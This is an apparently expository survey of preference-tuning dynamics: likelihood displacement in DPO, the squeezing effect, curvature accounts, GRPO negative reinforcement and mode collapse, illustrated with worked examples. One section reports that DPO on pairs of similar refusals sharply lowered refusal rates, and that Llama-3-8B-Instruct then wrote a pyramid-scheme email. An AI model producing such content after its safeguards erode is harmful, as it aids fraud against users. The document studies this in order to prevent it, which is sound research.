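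Training the unembeddings also produces the $\lVert h\rVert^2$ term in $U$, which opposes displacement. The three-token example leaves that term out, and including it would reverse the outcome. With only two dimensions, the starting probabilities imply a hidden state whose squared length is about 91, so the term would add an upward push of about 55, far more than the downward rate of 0.379. The example shows how a moving hidden state can lower the preferred token's probability, but whether this happens in a real model depends on the balance of all the terms.

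The theorem also makes the simplifying assumption that training can change each hidden state directly, as if it were a set of free parameters. In a real model, the hidden state is the output of many layers whose parameters are shared across all prompts, so a training step can't change it freely. Researchers have used the same simplification to study other features of neural networks. The theorem describes the change at only one instant of training, and adding up such changes over a whole run would take further analysis. Its value therefore depends on whether it leads to predictions that hold in ordinary models.

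### From single tokens to whole responses

A longer response has a hidden state at each position, computed from the prompt and the preceding tokens. If two responses begin with different tokens, they share only the first hidden state under the free-parameter assumption. At later positions, they affect each other through the unembeddings, which every position uses.

The theorem for longer responses keeps the terms for the first token and adds a term for every pair of positions, one in the preferred response and one in the rejected response. Each added term is the inner product of the two hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. When the coefficient is positive, similar hidden states make the preferred response less likely. A matching set of terms pairs positions within the preferred response, and there a positive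 coefficient and similar hidden states make it more likely.

On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets. Razin and colleagues therefore set them all to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ for the hidden state after the prompt $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a response $y$. Adding these up over a response,

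$$H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \qquad\qquad H_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition for a DPO step to lower that probability, $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_w\rVert^2 > 0$, but uses summed hidden states in place of gradients. The score therefore takes much less computation, requiring only one forward pass of the model over the data and no training.

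The same analysis helps explain why the two gradients usually point in similar directions, as Chen and colleagues found. For Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive. Because the coefficients were also mostly positive, the gradients overlap. Yang and colleagues computed the gradients themselves for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B and found a positive inner product for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. They attribute this to the two responses often meaning nearly the same thing, since in such datasets several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. In one of their examples, both responses are the single word "Female".

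Because almost all these inner products are positive, the score also depends on length. A long rejected response adds many positive terms, and a long preferred response makes $\lVert H_w\rVert^2$ larger. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B consists of two hair-braiding tutorials, a preferred one of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B consists of a 508-token preferred recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token rejected response that contains no recipe. A length-normalized version of the score removes much of this effect by using the average hidden state of each response instead of the sum.

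### Does the score identify the responsible pairs?

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. For each model they report on UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the further the probability of its preferred responses fell, without exception. AlpacaFarm gave similar results. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. These are ordinary preference pairs, so DPO doesn't inevitably make the preferred response less likely.

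The edit distance between the preferred and rejected responses did not predict when the preferred response would lose log-probability. When the same data was ranked by edit distance, the preferred responses gained log-probability in almost every group, and the few falls were small. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden states was no better a predictor. Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that a small edit distance can make the preferred response less likely. That may well be true in those settings, but in general data two responses can differ in most of their words and still have similar hidden states.

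*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes this evidence only to suggest that similar pairs might contribute more than others. That caution seems fair, because length affects the unnormalized score, and a long rejected response could also produce a large downward push simply because its gradient is a sum over more tokens. The ranking is better evidence of which pairs lower the preferred response's likelihood than of how much similarity in meaning contributes to the drop.

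### The influence of other pairs

Displacement occurs even in experiments that train on a single pair, but more data can make it worse. In the theory for one-token responses, training on a second prompt can make the first prompt's preferred token less likely, even if the two pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose the first prompt's pair prefers No to Never and the second prompt's pair prefers Sure to Perhaps. The hidden states of different prompts usually have a positive inner product, so training on the second pair also raises Sure and lowers Perhaps under the first prompt. If Sure was already more likely than Perhaps under the first prompt, the combined effect lowers the probability of No.

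Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared one gradient step on a single pair with one step on a whole batch. After the single-pair step, the preferred response and a response similar in meaning to it became more likely, while the rejected response became less likely. Many of the preferred responses became less likely after the batch step. The researchers attribute this at least partly to correlations in meaning between responses, which let an update for one pair affect another.

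Kim and colleagues measured their single-pair result after just one training step. Razin and colleagues trained for longer on one prompt, and the preferred token often became more likely during the first few steps before it became less likely. This difference in training length may explain why the results seem to conflict. Both fit the view that a pair's effect depends on how similar its responses are and how far training has gone.

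### Training a model to refuse

The one-token experiments are artificial, and the shift toward an opposite meaning on OLMo-1B was temporary. Safety training provides a more serious case. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. For each request in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

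Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In one pair, both responses declined to write an email advertising a pyramid scheme and offered other help, in slightly different words. As with No and Never, the difference between the responses in such a pair has little to do with refusing.

One pass of DPO over this data lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as mentioned earlier, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell similarly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the pyramid-scheme email when asked for it again after training. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the loss of refusals.

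They then compared several changes to the training:

| Training | Preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-CHES pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |

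The supervised term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. It opposes displacement by giving that response's gradient more weight. Each human-labelled pair contained one refusal and one response that complied, and the responses came from a range of models. For the last row, the experimenters kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers, so filtering mostly removed pairs of the latter two kinds. Training on either of those kinds alone also reduced refusals.

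Five percent of the training set is only about 18 pairs, so the filtered run involved much less training. That could explain why refusals did not fall sharply, but it hardly explains why they increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

In the last row, the exact refusals marked as preferred became much less likely after filtering, yet the models refused more often. The supervised term made those strings more likely but increased refusals less than filtering did. A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses therefore does not reliably show that training has gone wrong.

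### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does little harm when many responses are acceptable and the lost probability goes to another of them. If it moves from "No" to "no", or from one clear refusal to another, the user loses nothing. Razin and colleagues think this is often the case in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there despite making the preferred responses less likely.

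A drop in the preferred response's probability is more likely to do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that DPO tends to degrade performance on mathematics and reasoning problems, and that only a few responses to such problems are correct. If a correct solution becomes less likely, much of the probability it loses is likely to go to wrong solutions.

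For most prompts, it is hard to predict which kind of displacement will occur. The theory gives an equation for how the likelihood of any third response changes, based on how its hidden states align with those of the preferred and rejected responses. But the signs of the equation's coefficients depend on the model's predictions at every position, and Razin and colleagues could not say what signs the coefficients typically have for an arbitrary response.

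## Where does the lost probability go?

Probabilities sum to one, so when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, some other text must become more likely. To find out which text, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 off-policy preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the pair, including paraphrases, answers to other questions, and the words of the preferred response in random order. Every kind of response they tracked lost probability during DPO, although the preferred responses sometimes became more likely for a short time first.

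"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" attributes the shift to a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output moves probability from nearly all outputs to the one that was already most likely. The paper derives the effect for a single softmax, where it is easiest to follow.

### Penalizing one output

Suppose a model chooses among four outputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Training can move each logit freely, and it only pushes one output down, with no preferred output to push up. The log-probability of the penalized output $l$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total:

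$$\log p_l = z_l - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers this quantity changes the logits by

$$\delta_l = -\eta\,(1-p_l) \qquad\qquad \delta_j = +\eta\,p_j \quad \text{for every other output } j$$

The squeezing effect comes from the second formula. Training can make an output less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of its competitors. Raising a likely competitor's logit reduces the output's probability more, because that competitor makes up more of the softmax total. Each training step therefore raises each competitor's logit in proportion to that competitor's current probability.

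With a step of size 1, penalizing D changes the four logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The table compares this with penalizing B or A instead:

| Output | Start | After penalizing D | After penalizing B | After penalizing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

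Penalizing D lowers its probability by about 0.008. B and C together lose about 0.095, twelve times as much, although the training signal did not involve them. A gains everything the other three lose. Penalizing B lowers its probability by 0.144, which is most of the 0.177 that A gains. Penalizing A spreads its lost probability over the other three.

A step of any size must make the penalized output less likely and the most likely of the other outputs more likely. The step multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\delta_i}$, where $\delta_i$ is the change in its logit, and the softmax then divides by the average of these factors, weighted by the starting probabilities. An output therefore gains probability exactly when its factor is above the average. The penalized output's factor is below average because only its logit falls. The most likely of the other outputs has the largest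 factor, so its factor is above average. When the step penalizes D, the average factor is 1.76. The factor for A is 2.01, but those for B and C are only 1.22 and 1.09, so both lose probability even though their logits rose.

For the remaining outputs, Ren and Sutherland describe trends rather than guarantees. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. This squeeze is stronger when the model's predictions are more concentrated, the penalized output is less likely, or the step is larger. If all outputs start equally likely, there is no squeeze, and the outputs that weren't penalized share the lost probability equally.

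### Why an unlikely target makes squeezing worse

For a small step, a simple condition determines which outputs gain. An output $i$ other than the penalized one becomes more likely only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1 if one output has all the probability, and it is close to zero if many outputs share it evenly. In the example it is 0.538. Penalizing D sets the threshold at 0.528, which only A exceeds. Penalizing B lowers the threshold to 0.338, but C and D are still below it. Penalizing A makes the threshold negative, so every other output gains.

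Lowering the probability of a likely rejected response frees a lot of probability, which can offset the other outputs' losses as the logit of the most likely alternative rises. If the rejected response was already unlikely, there is almost no probability to free, so the most likely alternative gains mainly from the other outputs.

Ren and Sutherland simulated penalizing one of 50 outputs. When each had a probability of about 0.02, the penalized output's probability spread evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution concentrated on outputs 5 to 11. Penalizing output 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to outputs 6, 9 and 10. Penalizing output 42, with a probability of about 0.00001, raised output 11 sharply and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 outputs, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

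Squeezing should slow down once the favourite has nearly all the probability, because little is left to move to it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) may have observed this in a similar simulation. Penalizing an unlikely class caused extreme squeezing, but the update had nearly stopped, with a change of about three in a million.

Off-policy DPO often penalizes unlikely text, and the weight in its gradient only partly prevents squeezing because the weight depends on the margin. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of image-and-text models, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the weight protects against extremely easy rejected responses but not against moderately easy ones, for which they give a $\sigma(\beta m)$ range of 0.8 to 0.99. At 0.8 the weight is still 40% of its initial value, which supports their point. At 0.99 it is only 2%, so the danger must be much smaller.

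### The greedy choice in language models

A softmax makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so any probability that some tokens lose must go to others. Ren and Sutherland checked whether it went to the most likely next token. At each position in the preferred response, they gave the model the prompt and the response up to that point, recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token, and summed these values over the response. During eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63, while the responses they were tracking became less likely. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from about −130 to about −90.

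The sum uses the most likely token at each position given the preceding words of the preferred response, not the model's own earlier top tokens, so it is not the log-probability of a text the model would write. The most likely token at a given position can also change during training. The measurement therefore shows that next-token predictions became much more concentrated, as squeezing predicts, but not that the tokens that were most likely at the start of training gained the missing probability.

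Two further experiments by Ren and Sutherland support their explanation. In the first, they ran supervised fine-tuning for zero, one or ten epochs before DPO, and the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster after more fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning concentrates the model's predictions and makes the rejected responses less likely, and both should strengthen the squeeze. In the second, they included the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so these were already likely when DPO began. The greedy sum then dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than with the usual procedure. The second experiment is better evidence because it directly changes how likely the rejected responses are.

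The tokens the model gives the highest probability do not necessarily form a good answer. DPO can strengthen whatever tendencies the model already had, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this helps explain why some models repeat phrases afterwards.

### When the softmax terms cancel

The four-output example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred response. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, including that push removes the squeeze. Both tokens' log-probabilities depend on the same softmax total. Through that total, the upward push on the preferred token lowers each logit $j$ by $\eta p_j$, and the downward push on the rejected token raises it by the same amount. These changes cancel, so the net effect is to add $\eta$ to the preferred token's logit and subtract $\eta$ from the rejected token's.

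For example, if C is preferred to D, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to about 0.610, 0.174, 0.213 and 0.003. A, the most likely of the four, loses probability. The two softmax terms cancel here, and Razin and colleagues' proof for fixed hidden states relies on this. The proof does not rule out squeezing in longer responses, where the two terms can belong to different contexts and may not cancel.

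Suppose the preferred response begins "No, people use" and the rejected one begins "No, most of". Both start with "No,", so the upward and downward pushes there cancel completely. At the next word, the context is still the same, so the softmax terms cancel and the step directly pushes only the logits of "people" and "most". After that, the model makes separate predictions after "No, people" and after "No, most", so the softmax terms no longer cancel. Every later position in the rejected response receives a purely negative push, like the one in the four-output example.

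Penalizing a rejected response also changes the model's predictions in other contexts. If only the unembedding matrix is trained, a penalty in one context changes the logits in another by the same pattern, scaled by the inner product of the two hidden states. These inner products are almost always positive, so tokens that the model gave high probability while processing the rejected response get a boost in other contexts. Training on the preferred response has a similar effect with the opposite sign, so the two effects still partly cancel where the model makes similar predictions for both responses.

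Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. The four-output example shows the size of the effect only for the case where nothing offsets it.

### Three accounts of the destination

In Razin and colleagues' account, described in the previous section, probability moves along the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a more recent account in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. It uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss's slope changes as the logits move in a given direction. Like Ren and Sutherland, they assume that hidden states are fixed.

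They follow the model's error, which is its list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the labelled output and 0 for the rest. They split this error into components along the directions of curvature. Ordinary training shrinks each component, and a penalty makes it grow. For a small step,

$$e_k^{\text{new}} \approx (1 + \eta\,\lambda_k)\,e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the component along direction $k$, $\lambda_k$ is the curvature in that direction, and $\eta$ now includes the squared length of the hidden state. Components grow fastest in the directions with the greatest curvature.

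In the four-output example, curvature is strongest, at about 0.33, in the direction that raises A and lowers the other three, especially B. It is weakest, at about 0.013, in the direction that lowers D and raises the others almost equally. When D is penalized, the error has a larger component in the second direction, which is the change a developer would want. But relative to its size, the component in the first direction grows about 25 times faster, so most of the probability that moves goes to A.

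The labels do not change during the step, so the change in the error equals the change in the probabilities. In this setting, the curvature account and the squeezing effect therefore describe the same change, one through the error and the other through the probabilities, and they predict that the lost probability goes to the same place. In a toy model with three classes, Luo and colleagues trained on class 0 and then penalized class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both became less likely, and only class 0 gained. Their account also predicts that reducing movement in high-curvature directions should weaken the squeeze. When they tried an optimizer designed to reduce this movement on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the models' most confident responses did not gain probability.

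| Account | What gains probability | What makes the effect stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, Ren and Sutherland | The output the model already favoured | An unlikely rejected response and concentrated predictions |
| Embedding difference, Razin and colleagues | Tokens aligned with the preferred-minus-rejected direction, even unlikely ones | Preferred and rejected responses with similar representations |
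| Curvature, Luo and colleagues | The same output as under squeezing, if hidden states are fixed | Large curvature in the direction of the favourite |

The squeezing and embedding accounts differ most clearly when the preferred token is already the most likely one. An update that only pushes down another token would have to raise the preferred token's probability. Yet in Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments, these preferred tokens lost probability, often to variants of the same word. Squeezing cannot explain this loss because the softmax terms cancel in a shared context, but movement of the hidden state along the embedding difference can.

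The accounts also differ on which preference pairs are risky. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, which suggests that on-policy pairs are safer. Under the embedding account, on-policy pairs can still be risky, because two samples from the same model can be very similar. The pairs that weakened refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment were on-policy, so low probability of the rejected responses is not the only cause of serious displacement.

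For long off-policy responses, the rise in the greedy choice's probability supports the squeezing account. But Ren and Sutherland summed log-probabilities without identifying which tokens gained, so some of the gains could have gone to tokens that would also gain under the embedding account. The two mechanisms can operate together, and Ren and Sutherland consider Razin and colleagues' conclusions consistent with their own.

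### A test from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is another way to test these ideas. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. All the penalized answers are on-policy, since the model being trained wrote them.

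Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing occurs here too and limits the variety of solutions a model finds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and measured the average log-probability of greedy answers, which the model writes by always taking its most likely next token. This average rose from −124.3 to −122.4 on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and from −120.7 to −115.0 on the 2025 problems. However, the table gives the same final 2025 value, to seven decimal places, for GRPO and two other methods, which looks like a copying error.

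Other results in the same paper provide little support for squeezing. The similarity between sampled solutions barely changed under GRPO, falling from 88.34 to 88.18, which if anything suggests slightly more variety. After training on 3,000 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.0% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 43.3%, though the share fell slightly for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

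The paper also contains a sign error in its proof that lowering only the penalized token's logit makes nearly all other tokens less likely. They would all become more likely, by the same proportion. In the four-output example, lowering only D's logit by 0.99 would raise A from 0.700 to 0.704 and B from 0.200 to 0.201. Squeezing requires the favourite's logit to rise as well.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, report results that seem to contradict the squeezing account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using either only the correct answers or only the incorrect ones. They tracked entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. Training on correct answers alone quickly reduced entropy, and the trained model solved fewer problems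 than the base model when both had more than eight attempts at each. Training on incorrect answers alone kept entropy close to the base model's and improved accuracy on the first attempt. The resulting model matched or exceeded the base model even when both had 256 attempts.

The contrast is surprising because the two objectives are mathematically equivalent. The probabilities of all correct and incorrect answers sum to one, so raising the total for correct answers is the same as lowering the total for incorrect ones. If training could use every possible answer, the two gradients would be identical, so the difference must come from training on a limited number of samples over many steps.

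Rewarding a sampled answer also lowers the probability of the alternatives, including correct ones. Suppose A and B are both correct and the model happens to sample A. One update of size 1 that rewards A lowers B's probability from 0.20 to about 0.14, so the model will sample B less often and training will have fewer chances to reward it. Random differences in sampling can build up this way. Training only on incorrect answers avoids some of this, because it makes no update when every sampled answer is correct.

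In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) give a toy example of this kind of collapse. Six action sequences earned the same reward, but GRPO eventually put nearly all the probability on one of them. They also suggest that the effect of a penalty depends on the penalized token's rank, which is the most convincing way to reconcile squeezing with Zhu and colleagues' results. Penalizing the most likely token can flatten the distribution, as in the last column of the four-output table, while penalizing a less likely token can squeeze probability toward the most likely one.

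On-policy sampling mostly selects likely tokens. In the four-output example, the model would write A in 70 of 100 samples and D in one. If A is wrong, most penalties fall on A and spread its probability over the alternatives. An off-policy dataset can instead contain D as the rejected response every time the prompt appears. Negative feedback raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) claims that this drives models toward an irreversible loss of variety, but the same rule spreads probability out when the penalized token is the most likely one, so it does not always lead to collapse.

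On-policy training still penalizes some unlikely tokens, because an incorrect answer usually contains a few of them and the penalty applies to the whole answer. Peng and colleagues repeated Zhu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, tracking how far the sampled tokens moved toward the model's top choices. This movement was faster than under GRPO when the models trained only on correct answers, and slower but still present when they trained only on incorrect ones.

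## Why do other acceptable answers become rarer?

When a model concentrates its probability on a few favoured outputs, other good answers become rarer along with bad ones. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it answered California 95 times and named only two states. The other 48 are also correct answers, so a developer would have no reason to reject them. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, after the mode, the most likely output of a distribution.

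### Variety of wording and variety of content

An early systematic comparison is by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. For each of 500 posts they sampled 16 summaries from each model and scored how much the 16 differed:

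- **Distinct n-grams** counts the different short word sequences in the set, with a correction for length. It measures variety of wording.
- **Sentence-BERT** turns each output into a vector that reflects its meaning, then takes one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. It measures variety of content.
- **Natural language inference (NLI)** uses a classifier to find statements that contradict or imply one another. More contradictions give a higher score.

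The RLHF model scored much lower than the SFT model on diversity of wording and content, but about the same on NLI diversity. When Kirk and colleagues compared single summaries of many different posts, the RLHF summaries were again more alike, though the difference was smaller. They found no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instructions, and suspected that the measures work poorly on long outputs.

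Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two series of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The table gives the Sentence-BERT diversity of their final answers, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's:

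| Series | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

DPO removed more than a third of the diversity that the Instruct model still had after SFT, but only about a tenth of what the Think model had. The Think model's SFT data came from two teacher models, and little diversity remained when DPO began. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. How much diversity DPO removes therefore depends heavily on the earlier training. SFT doesn't always reduce diversity either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can raise or lower diversity toward the target, depending on the model and dataset.

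In the Olmo models, variety in wording and variety in content often moved in opposite directions. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's stories varied more in wording than the base model's (a score of 0.80, up from 0.23) but less in content (0.20, down from 0.54).

The same researchers found another mismatch in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), where they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries and measured its summaries of news articles. The wording score fell from 0.86 after SFT to 0.75 with DPO and 0.76 with KTO. The content score fell from 0.46 to 0.24 with DPO but only to 0.41 with KTO, so counting distinct phrases would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

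### Are the missing answers good ones?

Less variety does no harm if the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all outputs and over only the correct ones. If the decline came entirely from removing errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

The results differed widely between tasks. On a benchmark of instructions with format constraints, 83% of the decline remained when only correct outputs were counted. In mathematics the figure was 57% to 64%. On two programming benchmarks it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the decline there came from fine-tuning eliminating errors.

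On a set of school mathematics problems, about half of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and the correct ones amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. The tuned models gave more correct answers, but only 1.3 to 1.6 effectively different ones. Correct answers to these problems were already very similar before tuning, so the absolute loss of variety was small.

A diversity measure that accounts for quality can give the opposite ranking. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the finding that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. Both results can be true because a model that writes more good answers may produce more distinct ones in a fixed number of attempts, even if any two of its good answers are more alike.

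### What the training target asks for

DPO and RLHF share an objective, so we can work out whether a model that met it perfectly would lose acceptable answers. For one prompt, the objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The derivation of DPO took the best policy $\pi^*$, meaning the best set of response probabilities, as known: it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. To see why it is the best, substitute the matching expression for the reward, $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$, into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel:

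$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a bad one 0.5. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the ideal probabilities are about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The less common good answer rises from 0.2 to 0.35 because both good answers gain probability from the bad one. If good answers earn equal rewards, the target can't explain why some of them disappear.

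*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because it still allows an answer's probability to fall to one in a billion, so low that users would almost never see it.

Even small departures from equal rewards can have large effects. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $q$, the exponential factor equals $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 55% preference for $a$ multiplies its probability relative to $b$ by about 7, and a 60% preference multiplies it by about 58. The target can therefore favour one answer almost exclusively when only a slight majority of raters prefer it. *Verbalized Sampling* cites earlier work that attributes mode collapse to this tendency to favour the majority.

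In practice, DPO may not even receive those percentages. If a pair of acceptable answers appears only once in the dataset, with one marked as preferred, DPO keeps widening the margin between them. If the pair appeared repeatedly, with each answer preferred equally often, the loss would be lowest at a margin of zero, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay the same as in the reference model.

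### If raters favour typical text

Zhang and colleagues argue that the rewards themselves are biased. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a rater may score a conventional answer above an unusual one of the same quality. They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

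where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias (they also include a noise term, which cancels). Substituting this into the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above one, then scaling them to sum to one, increases the share of the most likely answers. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. Two equally good answers that start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then have weights of 0.36 and 0.16, which scale to about 0.69 and 0.31. With a power of 5, the split would be about 0.88 to 0.12. More preference data would not correct this, because the bias is in the ratings and a perfectly trained model would reproduce it.

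To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had equal correctness ratings. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A one-standard-deviation increase in the typicality difference raised the odds of a higher rating by 42% to 47%.

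Those values can't be inserted directly into the formula, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, inserting 0.57 would give a power of 6.7. For responses of 100 tokens, however, the equivalent weight on the whole log-probability is 0.0057, which gives a power of only about 1.06. The estimates therefore support the direction of the bias, but its practical size remains uncertain.

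Matching pairs on correctness also does not control for other kinds of quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model, even if raters have no bias toward familiar text. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same problem. Across four datasets, five base models assigned the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. GPT-4 labelled one of these datasets, so human psychology cannot directly explain the result there.

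### When training goes beyond its target

Training may not reach the ideal policy, and squeezing is one possible reason. In the earlier example with four outputs, penalizing D raised the ratio of A to B from 3.5 to 5.8, although the training signal had not compared A with B. The same effect on two good answers would make the rarer one rarer still, even if the raters were unbiased.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term of the objective and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the average reward is 0.5. Without the penalty, a gradient step of size 1 changes each logit by the output's probability times its reward minus the average. This raises the logit of the first good answer by 0.15 and that of the second by only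 0.10, so the first becomes more likely relative to the second even though both have the same reward. With the penalty, training to the optimum would restore the original ratio of their probabilities, but stopping early can leave it distorted.

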